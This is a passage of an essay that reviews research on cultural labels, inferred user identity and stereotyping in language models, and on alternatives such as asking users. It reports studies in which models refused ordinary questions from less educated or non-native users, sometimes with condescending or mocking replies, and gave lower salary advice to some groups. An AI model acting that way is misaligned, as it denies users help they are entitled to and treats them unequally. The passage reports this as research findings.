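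Local readers can judge wedding food more reliably than temperament. Each story had only one reader, and another person from the same town might have marked different passages. When two people checked the same quiz question, they agreed 78% of the time on whether it contained anything cultural. Earlier research on national character also found that people from the same country barely agree on what a typical citizen is like, and that the picture they share can be wrong. It would therefore be safer to use several readers from the particular place than one person to represent a whole country.

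### Leaving the markers out

The usual objection to removing cultural details and labels to avoid all these faults is that the model then produces a Western character by default. Writers who tested Fabula, a storytelling tool from Google DeepMind, complained about both these faults and the Western default. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one writer who deliberately gave no indication of background found that the characters "were white and middle class". Another used gender-neutral terms and kept getting a White man in his forties.

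Adding a marker didn't always help. A writer who asked for a Muslim character got a generic Muslim name and no other change to the story. She also wanted an older woman as sassy as the Central Asian women she knew, but the tool kept making the character bland. These remarks come from a few of the 25 writers in the sessions, so they don't show how often each fault occurred.

Other evidence supports the reply, with some qualifications. In the metaphor study, answers to prompts that named no country were significantly closer to the American answers than to another country's in 6 of 20 comparisons, and significantly further from them in 2. *Which India Survives Translation?* describes an experiment in which AI writing suggestions made Indian participants' texts more like Americans' (similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54) but had almost no effect in the other direction. Leaving out labels can also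 affect which groups appear. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found that when models invented workers for 41 occupations, they exaggerated existing patterns for Hispanic and Asian people but under-represented Black people in most jobs.

Models may be able to write stories that are neither bland nor inaccurate. Bhagat and colleagues counted the references to culturally specific things, such as foods, clothes and customs, in each model's stories and calculated the share that readers marked as wrong. Readers also rated how relatable each story was on a scale from 1 to 5.

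| Model | Cultural references per story | Share wrong | Relatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Aya 32B | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |

Llama had the fewest faults per story, but largely because it included few cultural references that could be wrong. Gemini included almost twice as many, got a smaller share of them wrong and wrote the most relatable stories. Six models are too few to show that detail makes stories relatable, and Gemini may simply write better. But the comparison suggests that a model doesn't have to leave out cultural detail to avoid mistakes.

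Facts about a person can supply detail that a label can't. For *Insidious by Design* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT to write about a character named Sioux McKenna, the name of a real South African academic. Given only the name, it placed her in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna made the same request from her own account, the character was a higher education researcher in the South African town of Makhanda, drinking rooibos tea and working on her students' theses.

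## Labels inferred by the model and unequal treatment of users

ChatGPT put Sioux McKenna in a New York apartment based only on a name. Assistants can infer a label for a user in the same way, from a name, a language or a favourite food. The user sees only the answer, so there is no visible label to correct.

The model can pick the wrong category, or it can pick the right one and apply it where it doesn't matter. Suppose three people ask how to turn down their manager's dinner invitation:

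- Rafael Kim has a Korean surname but grew up in São Paulo and works there. Advice about refusing a Korean superior would rest on the wrong category.
- Maryam moved from Iran to Toronto six months ago. "Iranian" is correct, but she wants to know how people refuse in a Toronto office.
- Youssef is a Coptic Christian in Cairo. If the model suggests that he plead the Ramadan fast, it has applied a correct label, Egypt, too broadly and so arrived at an incorrect one, Muslim.

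More accurate guesses about users' backgrounds would solve only part of this problem. Suppose 100 users share a name, 70 of them grew up in the culture the model associates with it, and that culture is relevant to the question for 30 of those 70. If the model adapts its answer to that culture for all 100, the adaptation suits 30 users, is unnecessary for 40, and rests on a wrong guess for the other 30. Correct information about everyone's background would prevent the wrong guesses, but the model could still adapt its answer unnecessarily for the 40.

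### Names and languages

Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, measured how much a first name alone changes a model's suggestions. They took 900 names from a dataset of Facebook users, 30 popular names from each of 30 countries. Each prompt gave the user's name and asked, in English, about food and drink, clothing or traditions. The main analysis covered four open models, with a more limited test of GPT-4o-mini.

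Another language model judged whether each answer presumed a particular culture, for example by mostly suggesting Korean dishes. Answers that drew on several cultures did not count. The judge was right on 91% of a sample of 300 answers that two people had also labelled. Because models favour some cultures even without a name, the researchers subtracted that default:

bias = share of answers presuming the culture when the prompt has a name − share when it has none

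If 25 of 100 answers to users with Japanese names presume that the user is Japanese, and 2 of 100 answers do so when no name is given, the bias is 0.23.

Names from Japan, South Korea, India and the United States had the strongest effects, with scores of about 0.2 to 0.35. Most names had much weaker effects. Averaged over countries, the share of answers that presumed a culture rose from 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. Some scores for Switzerland, Canada and Sweden were negative, meaning that a Swiss name, for example, made specifically Swiss suggestions slightly less common.

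When several countries share a name, the models tend to favour one of them. In about 10% of answers to users called Mark, the models presumed that the user was American, and in 1% that he was Canadian. The researchers also asked models to list the countries a name might come from and then to choose one. The models listed Brazil but chose another country for 55% of Brazilian names, and did the same with Canada for 92.5% of Canadian names. Guessing that Mark is American is sensible, since far more Marks live in the United States, but a model that always chooses the likeliest country will be wrong about every Canadian called Mark.

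The study used only first names, so it doesn't show how a model would respond to Rafael Kim. Its results do suggest that a model would be more likely to tailor answers to his Korean background than to his Brazilian one, because Korean names strongly affected the answers and Brazilian names tended to get more generic ones. The bias score also measures presumption, which isn't always harmful. Pawar and colleagues accept that a user named Takashi may welcome a sushi recommendation.

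On questions about values, names seem to be a poor substitute for explicit country labels. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, placed eight models on Inglehart and Welzel's map and compared the effects of names and country labels for eight countries. Names influenced the answers, but less reliably than country labels did, and the two effects were unrelated. A developer therefore can't test a model with country labels and assume that names will have the same effect.

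The language a person writes in is another cue. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They asked each model to answer in English as, for example, a "French speaking person", and separately gave it the questions in French. The table shows how far the answers moved from the model's usual position, which lies between −1 and 1 on each axis. Positive numbers are moves to the right or towards authoritarian views.

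| Model and language | Economic, persona | Economic, translated test | Social, persona | Social, translated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, French | −0.01 | +0.24 | −0.03 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Czech | +0.15 | +0.36 | −0.14 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Czech | +0.26 | +0.49 | +0.35 | +0.57 |

In these examples, changing the language had a larger effect than the persona. Labels worked better in the surveys of general values. The two results are compatible because "French speaking person" is a vaguer label than a nationality, and because Löhr and colleagues measured how far answers moved, not whether they moved closer to what French or Czech people think. Translation can also change how strong a political statement sounds, although multilingual annotators checked some of the translations. Whatever the cause, a migrant who switches to her first language because it is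 easier may get a different political answer without having asked for one.

### Guesses that build up during a conversation

Users who don't give their names still mention hobbies and meals. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used 14,000 artificial conversations to test whether three small open models infer a user's group from such remarks. Some simulated users began by stating their age, gender, race or social class, and others didn't. Each then asked for advice six times, mentioning either neutral things, such as bread, or things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup. The researchers used probes to look for the user's group in the models' hidden states.

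After six stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 classified 98.8% of users who had not stated a race as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked "What is my race?", or the equivalent for another attribute, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, so users would have learned little about these inferences by asking directly. But when a user who had discussed such topics asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

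Stating an identity helped, but it didn't always stop the models from inferring a different one. Probes indicated that Llama assigned users a different gender from the one they had stated in up to 38.6% of cases. Gemma's probe favoured the stereotyped group over the stated one for several groups, including white users. These conversations are more extreme than real ones, since few people mention six stereotypical things in a row.

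Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct the models by taking the weights that a probe uses to recognize the stated group, multiplying them by a constant and adding them to the hidden states. The models then rated the stated group as most likely in more than 77% of cases, even at the end of a conversation full of conflicting stereotypes. When the constant was too large, however, the models answered with only the group's name.

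The same method mostly failed for users who had stated no identity. Pushing the model towards "no information" generally made its answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group more often. The correction therefore mainly helped people who were willing to declare a label.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared film recommendations after pairs of conversations that differed only in cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration. The more the model's hidden states differed within a pair, the more the recommendations tended to change, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Removing the component of the hidden states along the direction of this difference often reduced the cue's influence more than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. But whether removing that component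 left other cues unaffected depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

In the study, cues associated with Black users changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with White users changed none of them significantly. One plausible reason is that the models' default recommendations already resemble what they would give a White user. If so, users close to that default would rarely notice inferred labels, and most complaints would come from other users.

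The second kind of error also appears when models try to learn a user's tastes. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), versions of GPT-5 were right only 40% to 55% of the time about preferences that users had hinted at. Across all the models tested, accuracy dropped when a preference went against the stereotype of the user's group. Maryam might mention twice that she likes blunt emails and still get an elaborately polite draft.

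### Whether some users get worse help

In 2023, a label sometimes made a model worse at chemistry, which is more serious than a poor sushi recommendation. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) had four models answer questions from 24 tests of knowledge and reasoning while playing one of 19 personas. For 80% of the personas, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 did significantly worse on at least one test than it did as a plain "human". When it played "a religious person", its accuracy in college chemistry fell by 69%. Sometimes it refused to answer because the persona supposedly lacked the ability, and sometimes it just made more mistakes. Instructions not to stereotype had little effect.

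GPT-4-Turbo was better, with 42% of personas affected. Gupta and colleagues also told the models to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities, which encourages them to act out stereotypes, whereas an assistant isn't told to mirror its user.

A later test found almost no unequal treatment of this kind. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave four newer models 1,800 exam questions and personas that varied by sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Of 720 comparisons between personas, five showed a significant difference, and only two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The models and prompts differed from those used in 2023, so the results are only loosely comparable, but exam scores no longer seemed a good way to detect unequal treatment.

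The same four models did treat users differently when asked what starting salary to request in Denver. The job and seniority stayed the same, and only the user's description of themselves changed. Of 400 comparisons between personas of the same type, 111 (27.8%) showed significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. Suggestions tended to be higher for expatriates and were mostly lower for refugees. The researchers then combined the personas with the highest averages into a male Asian expatriate and those with the lowest into a female Hispanic refugee. The expatriate got significantly higher suggestions in 35 of 40 experiments.

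The lower figure is bad advice for a user who asked how much to request, even if it is a realistic forecast given that refugees earn less on average. Asking for less because similar people earn less would help to keep their pay low.

Earlier studies also found gaps by country of origin. *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the jobs ChatGPT and LLaMA recommended to Mexicans consistently had the lowest median salaries. In *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers* (2024), which simulated newcomers to Canada, an OpenAI system tended to suggest jobs such as administrative assistant to people from one group of countries and software developer to people from another. The highest median salaries for the two groups were $59,000 and $89,000, respectively. These gaps partly reflect which jobs the models suggested, whereas the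 Denver test fixed the job in advance.

Country of origin also affected factual answers in some models. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of the user before questions about science and common misconceptions. For highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 did about equally well whether the person came from the United States, Iran or China. Claude Opus did significantly worse for Iranians. It also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Many of its refusals to less educated users were condescending, and some mocked their English.

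A language model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these may be caricatures, which could have exaggerated the effect. The models are also old now. The result still suggests Maryam's education would matter more than her nationality, because differences between countries were much smaller for educated users.

### Tests with cues from real users

Few people introduce themselves to an assistant as "a Hispanic person". In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used a more natural cue to identity, 8,011 real conversations from the PRISM dataset. They placed each conversation before questions about health, law, government benefits, politics and pay, and compared the answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B by the identity of the conversation's user.

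Both models suggested lower salaries to non-White users than to equally qualified White users. The largest average gap was just over $400. Both were also generally more likely to tell non-White users to see a doctor, except users of mixed ethnicity, who were less likely than White users to get this advice. It isn't clear which group is worse off, since unnecessary visits waste time and money and missed ones can be dangerous. But a doctor had confirmed that the right answer didn't depend on who was asking, so the models should have applied the same standard to everyone.

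In some areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users. This result may be less serious than it sounds. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured the probability of "yes", which can shift without changing the answer a user sees. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. The conversations differed in more than style, since people could bring up different topics or state their identity outright. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so race is also hard to separate from region.

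Religion also had large effects, with significant differences on at least half of the questions in some areas. This is the most relevant evidence for someone like Youssef, but it is weak because the analysis of religion didn't adjust for age, ethnicity or region. An apparent difference between Muslim and Christian users could be a difference between countries.

Weeber and colleagues compared real conversations with other cues to a user's gender, race or age, using seven models and more than 10 million answers. They tested 24 combinations of a task and one of these attributes. Answers differed significantly between groups in only 1 of the 24 when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in 9 when it was a real conversation, and in 20 when users stated the attribute themselves. They suggest that models treat such a statement as a request for personalization, even if it has nothing to do with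 the question.

Tonneau and colleagues also found little or no average difference between the advice given to Black and White users when race was signalled by names or earlier conversations, but often found a difference when it was signalled by dialect or explicit labels. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues made the answers more favourable to Black users and others made them less favourable. An audit that tested only names could miss unequal treatment that appears when users state their race.

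These results are compatible with the strong effects of names on food and clothing suggestions, because a name can change which dish a model suggests and still have almost no effect on whether it tells somebody to see a doctor. But the evidence on high-stakes advice is based mainly on American racial categories, so it is weaker evidence about other cases, such as a user in Brazil with a Korean surname.

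### When a difference is justified

Equal treatment doesn't require identical answers. A question about unpaid overtime may have different answers in New Hampshire and Ontario because the laws differ. Tonneau and colleagues therefore included the user's location in every legal question and all the legitimate reasons for a pay difference in every salary question. They used only medical questions whose answers did not depend on race or gender. Any remaining difference in answers between groups then counts as bias.

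When the questions are real, a medical answer that varies by gender isn't always a mistake. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea can be signs of a heart attack in many women. Similarly, the conditions of Maryam's work permit could affect whether she can safely quit her job, which is a reason to take the permit into account. But her nationality is only a rough clue to those conditions, and an Iranian-born Canadian citizen would need different advice.

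OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its rule that localization may change tone but not substance. A Korean greeting for Rafael Kim would be a mistake about tone, but a lower salary figure for a refugee changes the substance of the answer. A rule like this should exclude such a change whether the label came from the developer, the user or the model's guess.

Data-protection law regulates the label itself. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, prohibits organizations from processing personal data that reveal ethnic origin or religious beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other data. The case concerned publishing the name of an official's partner, which can reveal the official's sexual orientation.

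On that reading, a company that saved "probably a Coptic Christian" in Youssef's profile would need one of the exceptions, even if he had never mentioned his religion. Saving "lives in Cairo" would be easier to justify, because place of residence isn't on the article's list. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a pattern in a model's hidden states that lasts for one conversation and nobody at the company reads.

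## When a label is appropriate and what can replace it

The last premise in the case for labels is that an answer closer to the group suits the person better. That depends on what "appropriate" means, because an answer can be correct for the place, acceptable to most people there, or suited to the person who asked. If Mari turns down her manager's dinner invitation with a plain no, she breaks no company rule and gets the evening she wanted, but many of her colleagues may find her abrupt.

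In a study of four Asian countries, Yao and colleagues asked participants what their community broadly expects, even where they disagreed with it, and separately what they personally thought appropriate. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. When language models played members of these communities, their answers were closer to the perceived expectations than to the personal views in nearly every culture tested. So a label may be more useful for helping a model predict what people think others expect than what they want themselves.

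The phrase "most people there" is also a rough guide. On a questionnaire about values, the average gap between demographic groups within a community was 0.306, not much smaller than the 0.354 gap between communities.

### Four questions and the cost of a wrong guess

Suppose a Canadian in Osaka asks what to bring to the funeral of a colleague's father. Guests commonly bring condolence money in a special envelope, which few Canadians would guess, so the label "Japan" adds a lot. But the label has to describe the funeral, not the guest. It also isn't enough on its own, because some families ask guests not to bring money. A wrong guess would embarrass the guest and perhaps upset the family, but checking the funeral notice could prevent the mistake.

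A greeting requires much less information. Suppose Rafael Kim, the Brazilian with a Korean surname, is visiting a supplier in Rotterdam. A model that guessed his culture from his name might tell the supplier to bow and hand over a business card with both hands. Rafael would probably find this Korean etiquette odd in Rotterdam, but he probably wouldn't mind. The label adds almost nothing anyway, since the supplier can say hello and follow Rafael's lead.

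Career advice is different because a mistake can affect someone for years. If Mari wants to leave her job and open a bicycle repair shop, a model has to know that she lives in Japan to get the notice period, taxes and health insurance right. It doesn't need a cultural label to judge whether she should leave. Even if most people around her would advise her to stay, their opinion matters mainly when it has consequences for her, such as when she needs a loan from her parents. If a label made the advice more cautious, Mari would find it hard to notice, because she wouldn't see the advice she would have received without it.

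In end-of-life care, groups differ on average, and a wrong guess can do serious harm. The systematic review *What are the palliative and end-of-life care needs and preferences* summarizes a 2011 study by Martin of 4,214 American patients with lung or colorectal cancer. The share willing to spend all their personal resources to extend life was 80% among Black patients, 72% among Asian patients, 69% among Hispanic patients and 54% among White patients. Despite the 26-point gap, a majority in every group was willing, so a model that had to give one answer per patient would guess "willing" for all of them, whether or not it knew their group, and would be wrong about 40% of the time.

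Records of past treatment can be misleading too. Asian Americans receive more intensive treatment near the end of life than non-Hispanic White Americans and use hospices less, according to *End-of-life care among Koreans in critical care and community-dwelling Korean Americans*. But in *Attitudes Toward and Preference for Advance Care Planning Among Older Korean Americans* (Hong, Noh and Kim, 2019), the 31 older Korean Americans interviewed in focus groups preferred a natural death without life-prolonging treatment. Three focus groups can't show how common this preference is. Still, a model that inferred these people's wishes from how hospitals usually treat Asian Americans would have concluded the opposite of what they wanted.

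An approach that most relatives find acceptable can also conflict with what suits the patient. *End-of-life issues in the acute and critically ill patient* describes Hispanic and Korean cultures as treating medical decisions as the family's responsibility, but also warns against assuming that every member shares such attitudes. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* describes a young Latino immigrant woman with terminal cancer whose male relatives' dominant role limited direct communication with her. In another study, 24 Latinas with metastatic cancer worried about burdening their families with the news. A doctor who followed a rule of telling the family first might impose the burden such a patient feared. The label is a good reason to ask who should hear the news, because it is a poor basis for deciding that without asking.

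All four cases fit a simple rule. If *p* is the chance that a guess is wrong, *C* is the cost of a wrong guess and *q* is the cost of asking, then asking is worthwhile when

p × C > q

Suppose the annoyance of being asked a question counts as 1 unit of harm, and a wrong greeting counts as 2. Even if a guess at the greeting would be wrong 40% of the time, its expected harm is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so asking isn't justified. If a wrong guess about treatment counts as 1,000 units, a 1% chance of error gives an expected harm of 10, so asking is justified. The rule assumes that the user knows the answer, which the Canadian at the funeral doesn't.

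### What people do with lessons about culture

Teachers of intercultural skills have argued about a similar problem for decades. In 2000 the management scholars Joyce Osland and Allan Bird used the term "sophisticated stereotyping" for treating a generalization from research, such as a dimension score, as an explanation of everything a group does. One of their examples was Japan's high score for uncertainty avoidance, which would lead people to expect long, precise contracts, although Japanese companies often preferred short ones with deliberately ambiguous clauses. Osland and Bird wanted people to keep using such generalizations as first guesses and to learn which values matter in which situations.

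Teaching people about cultural differences may lead some of them to stereotype more. *Cultural sensitivity or cultural stereotyping?* (Buchtel, 2014) compared 34 students on a cultural psychology course with 20 on other psychology courses, before and after the teaching. The cultural psychology students gained more in cultural awareness and in reflecting on their own assumptions about other cultures. But those who got lower grades also came to agree more with stereotypes that research in cultural psychology doesn't support. Buchtel also measured prejudice but did not report an improvement in it.

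The study is small, and students usually choose their own courses, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. One possible explanation is that weaker students remembered that cultures differ but forgot how. If so, they resembled the models in the study of everyday norms, which gave different estimates for different societies but often put the differences in the wrong places.

Talking about culture can also distract people from other causes. *'Maybe it's culture and maybe it isn't'* (Means and Mackenzie Davey, 2023) followed an Indian-German team through a high-pressure project for 18 months. The members had little formal training, but they were keen to learn about one another's cultures and discussed them often. Over time, they began to stereotype one another and readily accepted cultural difference as the "cause and excuse" for problems, according to Social Science Space's *Rethinking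 Cross-Cultural Training* (2022). The study can't show that the discussions made things worse, because it covered only one team and had no comparison group. But an assistant could easily offer the same excuse. If it blames a missed deadline on a colleague's nationality, the user may not ask whether the deadline was realistic.

### Cultural competence and cultural humility

Doctors have debated this question at length. Training in "cultural competence" became prominent in the United States in the 1980s. According to *The CARE (Curiosity, Attentiveness, Respect and Responsiveness, and Embodiment) Model*, this training was often based on the assumption that clinicians struggled with patients from other backgrounds because they lacked information about those groups. When Jenks (2011) described the movement, a growing number of states required such training.

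Kleinman and Benson (2006), in *Anthropology in the Clinic*, object that cultural competency training often reduces culture to a list of traits. They describe a Mexican man in California who had HIV and rarely brought his HIV-positive son to the clinic. The clinicians attributed this to different beliefs about illness. An anthropologist talked to the man and found that he understood HIV and its treatment almost completely. He was a badly paid bus driver who often worked late shifts and had no time to bring his son as often as the doctors asked.

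*Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence* (Tervalon and Murray-García, 1998) describes a nurse caring for a Latina patient a few hours after an operation. A Latino doctor noticed the patient moaning and said she seemed to be in a lot of pain. The nurse dismissed this because a course in cross-cultural medicine had taught her that Hispanic patients exaggerate their pain.

Both articles also describe cases where knowing about a group helped. A doctor who has heard of coining, a Southeast Asian healing practice that leaves lines on the skin, is less likely to mistake a Cambodian child's marks for abuse. A Chinese student in the United States dropped out of treatment because her doctors used the terms "anxiety disorder" and "depressive disorder", which carried a severe stigma in her family. They re-established contact with her after switching to "neurasthenia", a term used in China. In these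 cases, knowledge of the group gave the clinicians another possibility to consider, whereas the nurse used hers to ignore a patient who was moaning in front of her.

Tervalon and Murray-García propose "cultural humility" as a better aim. It involves lifelong self-criticism, correcting the imbalance of power between doctor and patient, and working with communities as partners. In an interview, the doctor learns from the patient. One patient might be a Mexican American, a father, a husband, a Catholic, a mechanic and a night-school student, and only he can explain which of these matter to his illness.

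They also give evidence that unequal treatment doesn't always come from a lack of knowledge about a group. In one emergency department, Latino patients were half as likely as White patients to get pain relief for the same kind of fracture. A later study there found that doctors rated the two groups' pain as equally severe. The doctors apparently recognized the pain, so teaching them how Latinos express it probably wouldn't have closed the gap in treatment.

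Both sides have weak evidence about results. Kleinman and Benson write that evaluation research doesn't support the large claims made for cultural competence, and *What is culturally informed psychiatry?* repeats the criticism. But Kleinman and Benson defend their own approach with individual cases, not with a trial. The debate provides good reasons to ask patients about themselves, but it doesn't show how much they benefit.

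### Asking the user

Kleinman and Benson recommend asking a patient "What do you call this problem?" rather than asking what Mexicans call it. They suggest clinicians first find out whether ethnicity matters to the patient. If there is time for only one question, it should be about what matters most to the patient in the illness and its treatment.

An assistant could do something similar by asking the employee with the dinner invitation, "How does your manager usually take a no?" That gets closer to what the advice depends on than "Which culture are you from?", which would only replace an inferred label with a declared one.

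Every question takes time, however, and people use assistants partly to avoid effort. Kleinman and Benson warn that questions about culture can also make patients feel singled out. They have seen clinicians record a patient's explanation like a blood pressure reading and use it to end the conversation. An assistant could make the same mistake by treating one answer as a permanent fact about the user.

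### Values, situations and past choices

Another option is to replace the label with the user's own values. A country label doesn't specify whose values to represent, in which situations to observe them, or which signals reveal them, and Yao and colleagues argue that developers should decide each of these separately.

General questionnaires only weakly predicted people's priorities in concrete situations. Predictions from questionnaire answers about which of two values a person would rank higher were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model had translated people's rankings into the questionnaire's ten categories, and its mistakes may have lowered the result a little. Priorities could also reverse sharply between topics. Averaged over the four cultures, conformity had more weight than self-direction on questions of law and rights (0.201 against 0.153),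 but much less on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). A user who likes to make her own decisions about work might therefore still want to follow the rules in a legal dispute.

Past choices have a different weakness, because a user may prefer an answer for reasons other than its values. Yao and colleagues looked at the reasons people gave for preferring one answer over another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the answer's values, compared with 55.7% that mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% that mentioned factual accuracy. Even where the two answers differed most in their values, only 10.4% of the comments mentioned such agreement. People may leave some reasons out, but an assistant that stored every preference as evidence of the user's values would often be recording a liking for clear writing instead.

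People can share an opinion but base it on different values. Two participants wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the one from Singapore was concerned about accuracy and the one from China about public safety and social order. They might disagree about a story that was true but likely to cause panic.

The most direct signal came from asking people to rank the values relevant to a question and then write their answer. A language model judged the answer consistent with the chosen values in 95.3% of cases. When the researchers swapped the top two values, this fell to 84.5%, so the order carried some information. The high agreement isn't surprising, because participants were told to base their answers on the values they had just ranked. It also doesn't show that a model given the ranking would write better advice. Few users would rank values before asking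 an everyday question, but an assistant could ask whether they care more about being clear or avoiding offence.

### Changing the language of the prompt

Writing prompts in the user's language, as a way to avoid labels, can make models' answers match people's less closely, according to *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). The study compared six models with 598 European American and Latin American participants. The participants had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations, including emotions that bring people together, such as friendly feelings, and emotions that stress independence, such as pride.

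The models answered as people from the United States, Mexico or Chile. They received the Mexican and Chilean prompts first in Spanish, the language the human study had used with its Latin American participants, and then in English. The researchers gave a model one point for each human pattern it reproduced and subtracted one for each it reversed. Switching to English raised all six models' scores by one to four points. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 2 to 6, and GPT-4o mini from 3 to 6.

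Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the models have better access to knowledge about Latin Americans in English, but the improvement may have another cause. It came mainly from two patterns that involve comparing Latin Americans with European Americans, such as which group is more expressive overall. The original set-up used Spanish prompts for one group and English prompts for the other, so any difference in how a model uses a rating scale in the two languages would have distorted the comparison. Using English for both removes that problem whether or not the model has better information about Mexico in English.

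Prompting in English didn't correct every error. The European American participants expressed emotions that stress independence more strongly than emotions that bring people together. All six models reversed this pattern, even though the prompts for this group were in English from the start.

Spanish is also a broad label, since it doesn't distinguish Mexico from Chile or Spain. The language of a reply should depend on what the user can read comfortably. The earlier comparison of translated answers did not settle whether replying in that language also improves the advice.

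### Selecting cultural information for the task

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, start from the observation that general survey answers may not help with a specific job. Knowing how important family is to people in Turkey doesn't help a model much with recognizing abusive comments in Turkish. Their system, CultureManager, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives a few unlabelled examples of the task and the name of a culture, and writes web searches that might turn up relevant information.
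2. A search program collects and summarizes the pages it finds.
3. GPT-4o turns the summaries into about 1,000 training examples per culture, in the same format as the task.
4. The researchers use these examples to train a separate small add-on to the model for each culture, so that the cultures don't interfere with one another.
5. When a new text arrives, the model chooses which add-on to use. It can also choose none.

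Tests of the system covered ten tasks, such as detecting hate speech in Arabic and spam in Chinese, plus a true-or-false quiz about customs in five countries. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model flags something wrongly or misses something it should have flagged.

| Method | Ten tasks | Quiz on customs |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.3 | 42.2 |
| Cultural prompt | 48.7 | 31.6 |
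| Training on survey answers | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| Training on an expanded set of survey answers | 47.9 | 53.1 |
| CultureManager | 54.9 | 60.0 |

The cultural prompt helped with the tasks on average but lowered the quiz score for four of the five countries. The tasks and the quiz used different small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which may explain part of the difference. The unadapted quiz score is also worse than it looks, because about a quarter of the quiz answers were true and a model that called every answer true would score about 42.

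CultureManager did best on average in both tests. Its advantage was less consistent with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers tested in two languages. In Arabic, CultureManager scored 67.6, hardly better than the cultural prompt's 67.2. In Bengali, it scored 50.7, against 18.2 with the prompt and 33.0 with no adaptation.

The option to use no cultural add-on is the most attractive part of the design for anyone worried about stereotypes. But every test text came from one of the listed cultures, so the results don't show whether the model would leave culture out of a chemistry question. The model picked the right culture more than 95% of the time on most tasks. This was probably easy because it could often recognize the language, but a text in Arabic wouldn't reveal that Youssef is a Coptic Christian.

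The system can also create new stereotypes. No person checked the individual training examples. In one that Zhang and colleagues print, the claim that companies in Germany strictly follow rules and regulations is marked as true. A model trained on hundreds of such statements could do well on a quiz about customs and still misjudge a relaxed firm in Berlin.

### Personas with a realistic spread

Researchers who simulate a whole population need different people, not one typical citizen. Abels and colleagues, whose written value descriptions predicted national averages better than country names did, also tried to restore the missing variety. A common method is to raise a model's "temperature", *T*, a setting that makes unlikely answers more probable. On a rating scale, this usually moves the average as well. They corrected for that with the formula

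q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × e^(β r_k)

Here p_k is the model's original probability for answer *k*, r_k is that answer's number on the scale, and q_k is the new probability. The researchers choose β so that the average stays the same.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1%, 4%, 15%, 70% and 10% to the answers 1 to 5, so the average answer is 3.84. Setting *T* to 2 without the correction spreads the answers out but lowers the average to 3.58. With the correction, the probabilities become about 3%, 7%, 18%, 49% and 24%, and the average stays at 3.84. The researchers chose *T* for each question using people's real answers to the other questions. The corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones.

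This method is useful for estimating how divided a country is. It doesn't help Mari, because it makes unusual answers more common without identifying who would give them. Abels and colleagues say that it doesn't imply accurate predictions for individuals. It also needs detailed survey answers from real people in the country, which may not exist for the groups that models represent worst.

### Telling the model not to stereotype

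The easiest alternative is to keep the label and add "avoid stereotypes", but the evidence that this works is poor. In earlier experiments, such instructions had little effect on models' exam scores and didn't stop Gemini from repeating the same Indian metaphor for death. Telling models to ignore demographics sometimes increased stereotyping.

Abels and colleagues compared more than a dozen wordings of their prompt. One told the model to avoid stereotypes and idealized portrayals, and to prefer moderate answers when unsure. Accuracy varied only modestly between wordings, and the most accurate one didn't mention stereotypes. Because each wording changed several things at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that instruction.

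A more specific kind of caution did help. When the researchers had a language model turn survey answers into descriptions of a person, they sometimes told it to block unsupported conclusions. For example, saying that someone had voted shouldn't suggest a strong interest in politics. Descriptions written with this instruction predicted survey answers significantly better than those written without it.

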